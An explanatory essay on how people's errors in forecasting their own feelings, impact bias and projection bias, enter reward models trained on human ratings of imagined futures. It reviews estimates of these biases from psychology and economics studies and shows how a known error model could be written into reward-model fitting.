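# Correcting human forecasting errors inside learned value models

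## Ratings of imagined futures and the errors in them

A reward model, also called a value model, is a machine-learning model trained on human ratings or comparisons to score outcomes. Developers use these scores to steer other AI systems towards what people appear to want. Some of the outcomes are imagined futures, which people rate without having lived through them. Suppose a healthy rater of thirty reads two descriptions of her own life at seventy. In description A, she uses a wheelchair, lives a street away from her sister and sees friends most days. In description B, she walks without trouble but lives alone in a town where she knows few people. She picks B. Thousands of other raters answer similar questions, and a reward model learns from the answers to score lives like B above lives like A. If the rater is wrong about how using a wheelchair would affect her daily life, the model learns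 her mistake along with her preference.

Researchers have already collected data of roughly this kind. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement. They used the remaining pairs, about 23,000, to train language models to give each scenario a single number for its pleasantness. One pair compares being diagnosed with cancer on one's birthday with being diagnosed on one's wedding day, and few of the workers can have experienced both. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences of AI systems, presents descriptions of two states of the world and asks the respondent to choose the preferred one. The same question would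 suit human raters just as well.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, developers often take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, remove its final output layer, and put in its place a component that produces one number, the reward r. They then adjust the model until its rewards fit the comparisons that people made. The link between rewards and comparisons is a formula:

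P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0, she picks each option half the time. If A's reward exceeds B's by one unit, she picks A 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952.

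Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If 70 per cent of raters prefer B to A, the best fit for that pair alone puts B's reward above A's by ln(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 0.85/β. The comparisons determine only this difference. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of reward is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data could determine it. The overall scale is not identifiable either, since halving every reward and doubling β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. In practice, developers choose a value of β and keep it constant.

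Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that a constant β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise. Under this model, a rater makes more mistakes when the two rewards are close, but she has no tendency to err in a particular direction, such as underrating life in a wheelchair. If many of the 70 per cent chose B because they misjudged life in a wheelchair, the fitted gap is still 0.85/β. The formula has no separate term for the misjudgement, so it becomes part of r.

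### Impact bias

Affective forecasting is predicting one's own emotional reactions to future events. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) note in their review *Affective Forecasting* that people generally know which events will please them. They are worse at judging how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, and their more common mistake is to overestimate both, which is called impact bias. In one study, students about to be randomly assigned to dormitories predicted that living in a desirable or undesirable one would make a large difference to their happiness. A year later, the two groups were almost equally happy.

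One usual explanation is focalism, in which a person imagining an event thinks about little else. Football fans who predict their mood after a big win leave out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. When researchers asked fans to think first about the other things that would occupy them, their predictions became more moderate. A written description of a future can encourage the same error, because it mentions the wheelchair but leaves out most of an ordinary day. Comparing futures may add to the error. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) describes an "isolation effect", in which people who compare several outcomes focus on whatever differs most between them. The dormitory students gave more weight to the buildings, which differed a lot, than to the social life, which differed less, although they said when asked directly that the social life mattered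 more.

The other explanation is that people overlook their own power to adapt. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, proposed that a "psychological immune system" of rationalisations and other defences softens bad feelings, mostly without the person noticing. Forecasters don't account for it, so they expect to suffer for longer than they do. In one experiment that Wilson and Gilbert recount, people who failed to get a desirable job felt less upset ten minutes later if a single capricious interviewer had turned them down than if a panel had. One interviewer's judgement is easier to dismiss. The participants had not predicted that it would matter who rejected them. According to the review, people also adapt to good news. A student who gets an unexpected top grade is overjoyed, then works out why she got it, and the grade begins to seem ordinary.

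The two explanations may not fit every case equally well. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) cites work by Ubel and colleagues on how healthy people rate the lives of patients. Prompting healthy people to think about adaptation could bring their estimates closer to what patients reported, but prompting them to think about the rest of life, which had worked on football fans, lowered their estimates further. Neglected adaptation therefore seems the better explanation for the errors of a rater imagining life in a wheelchair.

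A crude formula is enough to express the direction and size of the error, whatever its cause:

forecast effect = κ × actual effect

This formula is a simplification adopted here for calculation. "Effect" means the change from the well-being that the person would otherwise have had, and κ (kappa) is the stretch factor. If using a wheelchair would lower the rater's satisfaction by 1 point on a ten-point scale and she forecasts a drop of 2.5, then κ is 2.5. A κ of 1 means no bias, and a κ below 1 means that she underestimates the effect. The formula does not separate an effect's strength from its duration, and it applies the same κ to every kind of event. When the actual effect is close to zero, as in the dormitory study, dividing a large forecast by it gives a very large κ that would be no guide to other events.

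### Projection bias

Loewenstein and colleagues define projection bias as exaggerating the degree to which one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. They illustrate it with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which office workers chose a snack to eat a week later, at an hour when they could expect to be either hungry or full. Some chose while hungry and others just after lunch. Among those who would be full when the snack arrived, 42 per cent of the hungry choosers asked for an unhealthy one, against 26 per cent of those who had just eaten. When the snack was due at an hour when they would be hungry again, 78 per cent of the hungry choosers wanted an unhealthy one, so they did adjust for the change in their hunger, but too little.

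Their rule places the forecast somewhere between the two sets of tastes:

forecast = (1 − α) × value under future tastes + α × value under present tastes

The projection weight α is the share of a person's forecast that comes from her present tastes. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she assumes her tastes will never change.

In *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, Kaufmann (2021) gives the example of Anna, who has an exam tomorrow and a projection bias (α) of one half. Each hour of study is worth 3 units to her. Studying is not unpleasant at first, but its unpleasantness rises by 1 unit with each hour, so she should stop after three hours, when it equals the benefit. At the start, feeling fresh, she predicts only half of the unpleasantness to come and plans to study for six hours. After two hours she has cut the plan to four, and after three she stops. Anna's bad forecast does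 her no harm because she can revise it as she tires. Kaufmann adds that she would take on too much work if she had to commit beforehand. A rating of life at seventy, given at thirty, is closer to the case with commitment, because the reward model keeps the rater's answer and nobody asks her again.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe some limits of the rule. A single α implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine predicts her tastes when thirsty exactly as badly as her tastes when addicted. It also rules out the possibility that people can imagine hunger well when full but cannot imagine being full when hungry.

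Impact bias and projection bias overlap. Loewenstein and colleagues count neglected adaptation as a case of projection bias, in which the "taste" that changes is how accustomed a patient has become to an illness. Suppose that the wheelchair would feel like a loss of 4 points to someone unused to it and 1 point to someone who has adapted. With α at one half, the rater forecasts a loss of 2.5 points. A κ of 2.5 produced the same number above, so we cannot tell from her forecast alone which formula describes her. In other cases the formulas give different forecasts. If a snack is worth 4 to a hungry person and 1 to a full one, a full person with the same α predicts that it will be worth only 2.5 to her when she is hungry, which is an underestimate. Wilson and Gilbert also acknowledge such underestimates, for instance among heroin users who have just injected and do not foresee how badly they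 will crave the drug later. A correction that shrank every forecast would make these underestimates worse.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose that each rater's score for a future is the true value, plus an error that all raters share, plus an individual error that is as likely to be high as low. Averaging many scores reduces the individual error. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.2. Averaging does not reduce the shared error. Healthy thirty-year-olds share an inexperience of wheelchairs, so asking more of them makes the average more precise without correcting the error their inexperience causes. Screening for agreement, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, does not help with shared errors either, since raters who share a mistake agree with one another.

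Much of the projection bias caused by passing moods cancels out across enough raters, because some rate on a good day and some on a bad one. The bias remains when raters project a condition that nearly all of them share, such as never having had to adapt to a disability.

Errors with a pattern can also do more damage than one would expect from their number. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after deliberately reversing 30 per cent of the answers. Reversing the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the signal the models had to learn and flipped 40 per cent of preferences in the smaller of two models, compared with 23 per cent when the clearest comparisons were reversed and most of the signal survived. Wu concludes that aggregation can deal with random noise, but that errors shaped by context resist the usual corrections. The reversals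 were artificial and unrelated to forecasting, so the experiment supports the general principle but gives no estimate for imagined futures.

All of this assumes that each rating has a true value around which the errors scatter, which is doubtful for some ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that aggregation recovers a signal only when raters understand the question alike, hold stable attitudes and answer through a method that does not distort them. They say that people faced with a novel scenario build a judgement on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Life forty years from now is a very novel scenario, so people probably judge it this way. A developer can learn something from such a judgement about what the rater weighs, but the rater might well weigh it differently next month.

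Where a systematic error exists and its form is known, some evidence suggests that knowing the form helps more than extra data. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts from a language model that already estimates fairly accurately how often a robot's push will end in a hazard. Training it on truthful comparisons with the standard formula moved its estimates away from the true probabilities. More comparisons did not correct the estimates, because the distorted ones fitted the formula best. Training on the same comparisons with a formula that contained the judge's actual rule did not cause this shift. The researchers knew that rule exactly, but nobody yet knows the exact rule behind a person's ratings of an imagined old age.

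The proposal for imagined futures is similar. A developer writes down an error model, a rule that includes κ or α and describes how a person's underlying values become the ratings she gives. The developer then uses the rule to infer the values from the ratings, and trains the reward model on the inferred values. One difficulty with this is identification, since the same ratings may fit a person who values walking very highly and a person who values it moderately but overestimates how bad losing it would be. The other is authority, since someone has to decide when a model may set aside what a person says she wants in favour of what she would supposedly have said without the error.

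## How large the forecasting errors are, and for whom

A developer needs a value for κ or α to correct a forecasting error, but psychologists seldom report either. They usually report a standardised effect size, which is the average gap between what people forecast and what they felt, divided by a standard deviation. The two common versions, Cohen's d and Hedges' g, are nearly equal except in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

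An effect size compares the gap with the spread of people's ratings, while κ compares the forecast with what the event actually did to them. Converting one into the other takes both the standard deviation and the actual effect:

κ = 1 + g × standard deviation / actual effect

If g is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, forecasts overshoot by about 1 point. κ is then 1.35 if the event actually changes people's happiness by 3 points, but 3.1 if it changes it by half a point. A developer who knew only g could therefore justify either a mild correction or a drastic one.

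### Estimates of κ from experiments

The early studies by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues found the gap for many kinds of event, but they are a poor source of values for κ. *Time heals all wounds* (Crawford and Marsh, 2023) describes one in which people who had just voted for a state governor predicted how happy they would be a month later. Those whose candidate won were about as happy as they had expected, while those whose candidate lost were much less unhappy than they had expected. A single κ cannot describe both groups, and for the losers the denominator may be tiny, as it was in the dormitory study.

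The size of the error also depends on when the question is asked. Crawford and Marsh recount a study of driving tests by Finkenauer and colleagues, in which people expected their feelings about passing or failing to fade steadily, but the feelings faded much faster. A κ measured on the day of the test would therefore differ from one measured weeks later.

Laboratory studies measure the errors more cleanly. In *Be optimistic or be cautious*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2022) had 84 students in China play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Each student made an offer to a fictitious partner whose response the researchers controlled. Before playing, the students predicted how happy they would feel if their offer was accepted and how sad if it was refused. The 42 students whose offers were accepted had predicted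 happiness of 7.05 on a scale from 1 to 9 and reported 6.35 (d = 0.64). The 42 whose offers were refused had predicted sadness of 6.29 and reported 5.78 (d = 0.34). In a second study, with 96 people in each condition, the effect sizes were 0.47 and 0.41.

Even these figures do not determine κ, because they are levels of happiness and κ is calculated from changes. If the successful students would otherwise have been at 1, the bottom of the scale, κ is 6.05/5.35, or 1.13. If they would have been at the midpoint, κ is 2.05/1.35, or 1.52. In a pilot study, the researchers measured positive feelings after both acceptance and refusal. The forecast difference between the two outcomes was 5.13 points and the actual difference was 4.85, which suggests a κ of about 1.06. Raters who compare two futures are also judging a difference between two outcomes.

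Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, did measure changes. Their 56 volunteers won or lost between 20 pence and £12 by picking one of two shapes. In some blocks of trials they rated how they expected to feel, and in others how they felt once they knew the result. The researchers subtracted the rating that went with winning or losing nothing, then fitted a curve:

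feeling = slope × amount^ρ

When the exponent ρ is below 1, each extra pound adds less feeling than the one before. The slopes for expected and actual feelings were close, at 0.857 and 0.819, and did not differ significantly. The exponents did differ, at 0.512 for expected feelings and 0.425 for actual ones (d = 0.44). People's actual feelings levelled off sooner than they had expected. Dividing one curve by the other gives a stretch factor that depends on the amount x in pounds:

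κ(x) ≈ 1.05 × x^0.087

κ is about 1.05 at £1 and about 1.28 at £10. If we treat the slopes as exact, the confidence interval for the difference in exponents gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 for κ at £10. The calculation uses group averages, and nobody in the experiment won or lost more than £12, so it shouldn't be used to estimate κ for a loss as large as a house.

How κ grows with the stakes matters more to a developer than its average. If raters exaggerated every effect by the same factor, they would still rank the outcomes correctly. They get the order wrong when they exaggerate some effects more than others, and correcting with a single constant κ cannot fix that.

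Charpentier and colleagues also asked the same volunteers to choose between gambles and sure amounts. A loss and a gain of equal size had equal effects on their feelings. But when a gamble combined a possible gain with a possible loss, the volunteers gave more weight to their feelings about the loss. A κ estimated from ratings of feelings would miss this extra weight, so it may not suit a reward model that learns from choices.

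### The dispute over what the questions ask

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that much of the measured gap between predicted and actual feelings comes from the procedure. A typical study asks people how happy they will be in general some time after an event. Because the researcher has just mentioned the event, forecasters may think the question is about how they will feel about it. Weeks later, when the event is far from their minds, people report their general happiness. The researcher then counts the difference between the two answers as forecasting error, although people may have been answering different questions. In their meta-analysis and experiments, Levine and colleagues found that people were more accurate when both questions were about their feelings towards the event.

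Suppose a woman feels 3 points worse whenever she thinks about her wheelchair, and she thinks about it for a fifth of the day. On average, it lowers her mood by 0.6 points. If she had forecast a loss of 3 points, she would have been exactly right about her feelings towards the wheelchair (κ = 1), but her forecast would have been five times the actual drop in her general mood (κ = 5).

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They summarised the opposing view as the claim that people overestimate how long feelings last but overestimate their initial intensity less than earlier research had suggested. They objected that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted this claim and classified studies using a faulty scheme. They also said that Levine and colleagues had miscoded some studies and, in others, had merged conditions designed to push forecasts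 in opposite directions. This last complaint is serious in principle, because opposite effects can cancel out when averaged.

Levine and her colleagues then repeated the analysis with the exclusions and recodings that Wilson and Gilbert had recommended, and reported the same pattern. Forecasts were more accurate when people described their feelings about the event, or described their feelings straight away, than when they described their feelings in general after a delay. They added that new analyses of their own experiments ruled out focalism and individual differences as explanations.

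Both sides accept that forecasts of general happiness after a delay tend to be too extreme. They disagree about why, and about how much people also misjudge their first reactions. The ultimatum game measured first reactions, since the students rated their feelings right after learning the result, and those feelings still fell modestly short of their forecasts. In a grant summary on Grantome, Lench and Levine describe preliminary results in which people overestimated the frequency and duration of their emotional reactions but were far more accurate about intensity.

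The remedy for a reward model depends on the cause of the gap. If a developer wants to score whole lives but asks raters how they would feel about using a wheelchair, the ratings will be too extreme even if every rater imagines her feelings perfectly. Rewording the question might fix that. The developer needs κ only if raters also misjudge how they would feel, because rewording would then leave some of the error in place. The value of κ has to come from studies that asked the same question the raters answered.

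The best pooled figure comes from *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022), which draws on the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected. Mathony and Messerli kept the studies about happiness in general and left out the roughly 30 per cent that asked about particular emotions. Across 44 studies of ordinary events such as football games, with 4,104 participants, the weighted average effect size was 0.70. If Levine and colleagues are right, part of that figure comes from the wording of the questions. Mathony and Messerli also used absolute values so that overestimates and underestimates would not cancel out. The 0.70 therefore measures the size of the errors but not their direction, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to shrink or enlarge a forecast.

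Mathony and Messerli were mainly interested in "transformative" experiences. The philosopher L. A. Paul holds that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, both teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and change what she cares about, so she cannot work out their value beforehand by imagining them. Life with a serious disability might qualify. They expected forecasts of such experiences to be worse if Paul is right, but the effect size was 0.71, almost the same as for ordinary events, and they concluded from a statistical test that the two figures were equivalent. However, only four studies, with 926 participants, concerned transformative experiences, and judging by its 2,367 degrees of freedom, the test treated people rather than studies as its units. Four studies could easily agree with the other 44 by chance. The result gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliar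 futures produce much larger errors, but the evidence is too weak to base a correction on.

### Good events and bad events

More recent studies disagree about the direction of the error. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, list 24 sets of results from the last few years, some of them from the same study. Negative feelings such as fear or regret feature in 21 of them. People overestimated these feelings in 16 cases, underestimated them in 2 and made no significant error in 1, while the last 2 give no direction. For positive feelings the count is 6 overestimates, 6 underestimates, 2 without significant error and 3 without a direction. (Where a result was mixed, this tally goes by the significant errors.)

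This tally doesn't account for the size of the studies, and it groups results by feeling rather than by event. For example, one of the underestimates of positive feeling comes from voters whose candidate had lost. They felt better than they had expected, as impact bias predicts. Even so, the contrast between 16 to 2 for negative feelings and 6 to 6 for positive ones is hard to dismiss. There is much better evidence for shrinking forecasts of misery than for shrinking forecasts of joy.

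Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, found a similar contrast with a question that meets the objection of Levine and colleagues. They asked 295 people recruited at a hospital in Belgium to name an event in their lives that was certain to happen four weeks later. The events included buying a house and having to give relatives a bad diagnosis. Participants predicted how they would feel about the event, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), and the researchers phoned them within eight hours of it to ask how they felt about it.

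| Kind of event | Forecast | Felt | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5.72 | 6.51 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Good | 8.01 | 8.29 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

After both good and bad events, people felt better than they had forecast. That agrees with impact bias for bad events but is the opposite for good events, where κ would be slightly below 1. If we take the middle of the scale, 5.5, as neutral, the formula for κ fails for the bad events, because people felt mildly good after them on average and there was no harm for a forecast to exaggerate. The wide mixture of events may partly explain this, and Christophe and Hansenne urge caution for that reason.

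They also suggest that certainty made a difference, because their participants knew what was coming, while classic studies dealt with elections and matches that could go either way. Gambling experiments have found that the odds of an outcome influence forecasts more than they influence the eventual feeling. Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, mentions a broader pattern in earlier research, in which people tend to overestimate their reactions to large, distant and unexpected events and underestimate their reactions to small, near and expected ones. If that pattern holds here, raters would overestimate the effect of a disability at age seventy, although the pattern comes from research on far smaller events.

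Some conditions may be exceptions, with κ below 1. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people undervalue relief from conditions that are hard to imagine and hard to adapt to, most likely mental illness and chronic pain. Motives could also change the size of the error. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people motivate themselves to act by exaggerating how good or bad an outcome will feel. A paid rater reading about a stranger's retirement lacks the motive that a student has before an exam, so she might exaggerate less.

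### Estimates of α

The snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen predates the formula for projection bias, but its percentages give a rough α. Of the workers who were hungry both times, 78 per cent wanted an unhealthy snack, which can represent hungry tastes. Of those who were full both times, 26 per cent wanted one, which can represent full tastes. Among hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full, the figure was 42 per cent. That is 16 points above full tastes out of a possible 52, so α is about 0.31. Converting the percentages into rewards with the logistic formula before calculating α also gives 0.31.

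This estimate covers one direction only, from hungry to full. It also assumes that people predict correctly when their present and future states match.

*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) tests for the bias outside the laboratory, using orders of cold-weather items. The temperature on the day someone orders a winter coat has little to do with how useful the coat will be over the winter, so it should not affect whether she keeps it. Conlin and colleagues estimated that when the temperature on the order date is 30°F lower, the probability that the buyer returns the item is 3.95 per cent higher. This fits the idea that customers who are cold when they order overrate how much they will want the coat. They also estimated the size of the bias, α, using a structural model, which explicitly describes how buyers decide. The return rate alone is not enough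 to determine α, because it also depends on such things as the price and the trouble of sending the coat back.

In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, Busse, Pope and colleagues used data on more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house purchases. The weather on the day of purchase strongly affected whether buyers chose a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. Cars are expensive and last for years, so high stakes do not seem to prevent the error. The cause of this pattern is less certain. A sunny day might make people misjudge how much they will enjoy a convertible in November, or it might simply bring convertibles to mind, and purchase data alone would look much the same either way.

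Other studies concern effort. Kaufmann cites an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin that found projection bias in people's choices about unpleasant tasks, and work by Acland and Levy that found it in people's predictions of how often they would go to the gym. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found that people also project their own present state onto others when the choice is about effort. A tired rater who is asked about a stranger's future might therefore overrate how tiring that person's life would be. Kaufmann's α of one half for Anna, the student with an exam, illustrates the model and is not an estimate of the bias.

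Hunger, cold and fatigue come and go, and Kaufmann points out that adults misjudge their future hunger even after feeling it many times. A thirty-year-old rater imagining what she will care about at seventy has no such practice, and her tastes will change slowly and perhaps permanently. Her α could therefore be higher than 0.31. But she may also know in general terms that old people want different things, and could deliberately allow for this, which a hungry person does not do. The snack experiment cannot show whether her α is higher.

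### One rater and the average rater

Even if a developer finds a good estimate for the right kind of event, it will be an average over people who differ. In the ultimatum game, students whose offers succeeded overestimated how happy they would feel by an average of 0.70 points. Dividing this by the d of 0.64 gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for the individual gaps. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, roughly a quarter of these students felt happier than they had forecast. Subtracting 0.70 from everyone's forecast would bring about 63 per cent of them closer to what they felt and take the other 37 per cent further away. For the students whose offers failed, the split would be 57 to 43.

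The same correction works far better on an average forecast. Across 100 such students, individual differences would shift the mean gap by only about 0.1 points either way, so subtracting 0.70 from the mean forecast would remove nearly all of the error. This is a reason to correct what a reward model learns from many raters and leave single ratings alone, but only if the raters resemble the people in the study and are judging a similar event. Part of the spread is also noise, because a person may give the same feeling a 6 one day and a 7 the next. The true spread in bias is therefore smaller than 1.1 points, but measuring how much smaller would require asking each person more than once.

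A personality questionnaire would not tell a developer whose ratings to adjust. In Christophe and Hansenne's study, individual errors ranged from 5 points too low to 4 points too high, and the reported spreads imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, three times the average error. Earlier studies had linked emotional intelligence to better forecasts. Christophe and Hansenne entered it into one regression with extraversion, neuroticism, optimism, general happiness, the importance of the event, how often the person had experienced it before, and whether it was good or bad. Only whether the event was good or bad predicted the error, and all eight variables together explained 4 per cent of the variation.

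However, people who expected to feel better generally did, with a correlation of 0.70 between forecast and feeling. Patel and Urry describe a meta-analysis that found a similar pattern: people look inaccurate when researchers subtract feelings from forecasts, and much more accurate when researchers correlate the two. This is somewhat encouraging for a reward model that learns from comparisons, but the correlation compares different people who experienced different events, whereas the model depends on each rater ordering several futures correctly.

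Experience seems to improve forecasts little. Crawford and Marsh cite a study by Ayton and colleagues in which people who had failed a driving test before were no better at predicting how another failure would feel. Feedback on earlier predictions may help more, though raters of a distant future don't get any. Kaufmann mentions an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann on a related error, in which people's predictions about their own behaviour became less over-optimistic after they had seen the results of earlier predictions.

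The error may also depend on whose future is being forecast. Barkan asked 120 students in Israel to plan whether they would accept a second gamble after winning or losing an identical first one, then let them decide again once they knew the result. Some decided for themselves, some "through the eyes" of a regular student and some through the eyes of a close friend. Those deciding for themselves planned to accept 63 per cent of the gambles after a win, but accepted 56 per cent. Acceptance fell from 68 to 47 per cent for the regular student and rose from 42 to 62 per cent for the friend. The regular student and the friend never played, so the last two changes show how participants revised their guesses, not how accurate those guesses were. They still give a reason to doubt that a κ estimated from people forecasting their own feelings would suit raters who judge a character's life in a scenario.

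Nearly all of the evidence on both biases concerns events in the forecaster's own life, most of them no more than about a year away. None of the κ or α values in the table below comes from people who rated an imagined future decades ahead.

| Error | Estimate | Range | Setting | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact bias, small sums of money | κ ≈ 1.28 at £10 and 1.05 at £1 | About 1.1 to 1.4 at £10 | 56 volunteers, feelings straight after the result (Charpentier and colleagues) | Moderate up to £12, none beyond |
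| Impact bias, accepted offer | κ ≈ 1.13 | 1.06 to 1.52, depending on the baseline | 42 students in an ultimatum game (Liu and colleagues) | Moderate that κ exceeds 1, low for its size |
| Error in forecasts of general happiness | g ≈ 0.70, in either direction | 0.70 for ordinary events, 0.71 for transformative ones | 48 studies with 5,030 people (Mathony and Messerli) | Moderate that errors are common, low for any value of κ |
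| Bad events in one's own life | Forecasts 0.79 points too gloomy out of 10 | Single errors from −5 to +4, good events included | 295 adults, event four weeks away (Christophe and Hansenne) | Moderate for the direction, no usable κ |
| Good events in one's own life | Forecasts 0.28 points too low out of 10 | As above | As above | Low, since other studies find overestimates |
| Projection bias, hunger | α ≈ 0.31 | Unknown | Office workers choosing a snack a week ahead (Read and van Leeuwen) | Low, from one experiment and one direction |
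| Projection bias, weather | Returns 3.95 per cent likelier per 30°F drop | Unknown | Catalogue orders of cold-weather items (Conlin and colleagues) | Moderate that the weather sways buyers, no α from this figure |
| Either bias, life decades ahead | No value | κ could be above or below 1 | No setting above is close | Very low |

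## Writing a known error into the reward model

Psychologists have not measured κ or α for ratings of life decades ahead. If a developer had a reliable estimate anyway, she could work backwards from the ratings to what the raters value.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is an established technique in economics and computer science. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both fields do this by assuming a rule that leads from preferences to choices. The usual rule is that people maximise the reward they expect, while influences that the observer cannot see make their choices look partly random. One study in their survey estimated Danish car buyers' preferences from their purchases when Denmark had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effects of a lower tax, which past data could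 not show. A developer who corrects forecasting errors also wants to know about a situation that nobody has observed, in which raters know what each future would be like.

### Fitting with the error and optimising without it

The developer starts by choosing an error model. For impact bias, it could be the formula with κ, using a separate κ for each kind of future. She then places the error model between the reward and the rating. In the standard formula, the rater compares the rewards r(A) and r(B). In the new one, the rater compares two forecasts, f(A) and f(B), which the error model calculates from the rewards:

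P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(f(A) − f(B)))

If raters score each future instead of comparing two, the developer fits f(A) directly to the score for A.

The developer then fits the model as before, except that the forecasts, rather than the rewards, now have to match the choices. She can fix κ at a published value or give it a prior, a range of possible values with a probability for each. After fitting, she removes the error model and uses r alone to train other AI systems. If she left the error model in place, those systems would learn to bring about futures that raters expect to like, including ones they are wrong about.

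The simulations in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) separate a person's error from a machine's goal in this way. The simulated human discounts the future hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + γt) of its full value. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so someone can plan to walk past a temptation but give in when they get close to it. The machine has to infer γ from the human's behaviour. It does its own planning with a constant discount factor of 0.95 per step, which does not cause such reversals. The human took an inconsistent path that the machine would not have chosen when γ was 2 or more, but the two agreed when γ was 0.5 or less.

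### When a correction changes the ranking

Suppose that raters exaggerate the effect of every future by the same κ. The formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(κr(A) − κr(B))) = logistic(βκ(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the product βκ affects the predictions, so the developer cannot estimate β and κ separately from the comparisons. The correction would not change the order of the futures, so it would matter only if the developer later weighed the rewards against something on a different scale, such as the cost of a policy in euros.

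The ranking of the options can change when κ differs between them. In an invented example, life today counts as 0, and two futures, A and B, are both worse. Raters forecast A correctly but expect B to be twice as bad as it would really be.

| Future | Actual value | κ | Forecast | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 2 | −6 | −3 |

B is better by 1 point, but raters expect A to be better by 2 points. With β at 1, they choose A 88 per cent of the time, since logistic(2) is 0.88. If they had forecast both futures correctly, they would have chosen A only 27 per cent of the time. A standard reward model would learn from these choices that A is 2 points above B. With the error model in place, rewards of −4 for A and −3 for B fit the same choices.

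Comparing A with B shows only that r(A) − 2r(B) equals 2, which is not enough to determine those two numbers. Rewards of 0 and −1 would also satisfy the equation, but they would put A first. The choice of zero matters here, unlike in the standard model, because adding 1 point to both rewards narrows the gap between the forecasts by 1 point. The developer has to decide which baseline κ stretches the effects away from and include that baseline among the options.

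If the baseline is life today, raters would prefer it to A about 98 per cent of the time and to B about 99.8 per cent of the time. Such one-sided answers provide little information, so the developer would need about 1,600 of them to estimate B's forecast with a standard error of half a point using only comparisons between B and life today. Adding comparisons with futures that lie between the two, such as A, would reduce that number, and asking raters for scores might too.

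Raters can make unequal errors and still rank two futures correctly. Because A is really 4/3 as bad as B, raters who judge A correctly get the order wrong only if κ for B exceeds 4/3. The laboratory estimates for small sums of money and for an accepted offer were between 1.05 and 1.28, which would be too low to reverse the order. If errors about distant futures are as small, a correction will mostly affect the ranking of futures that are close in value.

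Using a prior instead of a fixed κ can also change the result. Suppose the developer considers a κ of 1 and a κ of 2 equally likely for B. The ratings may well not change her mind, since a rater who truly valued B at −6 would give the same answers. If they don't, B is worth either −6 or −3, averaging −4.5, and a system that maximises expected reward would still choose A.

Real descriptions are harder because they combine several changes. The woman who imagines her life at seventy weighs a wheelchair against the company of her sister and friends, and she may exaggerate the wheelchair's effect more than that of the company. A single κ for the whole description would be wrong for both parts. The error model could give each part its own κ and add up the results, but then the reward model would have to score the parts separately instead of giving the whole text one number.

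### Reversing projection bias

For projection bias, the developer solves the earlier formula for the value under future tastes:

value under future tastes = (forecast − α × value under present tastes) / (1 − α)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that α is 0.4, a future is worth −6 to the rater by her present tastes, and her forecast is −3. Present tastes contribute 0.4 × −6 = −2.4 to the forecast, leaving −0.6. Dividing that by 1 − α = 0.6 gives a value of −1 under her future tastes.

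This requires two answers from each rater, because the developer also needs the value under present tastes. She could ask how the rater would feel if the change happened tomorrow, but impact bias could distort the answer because it is itself a forecast.

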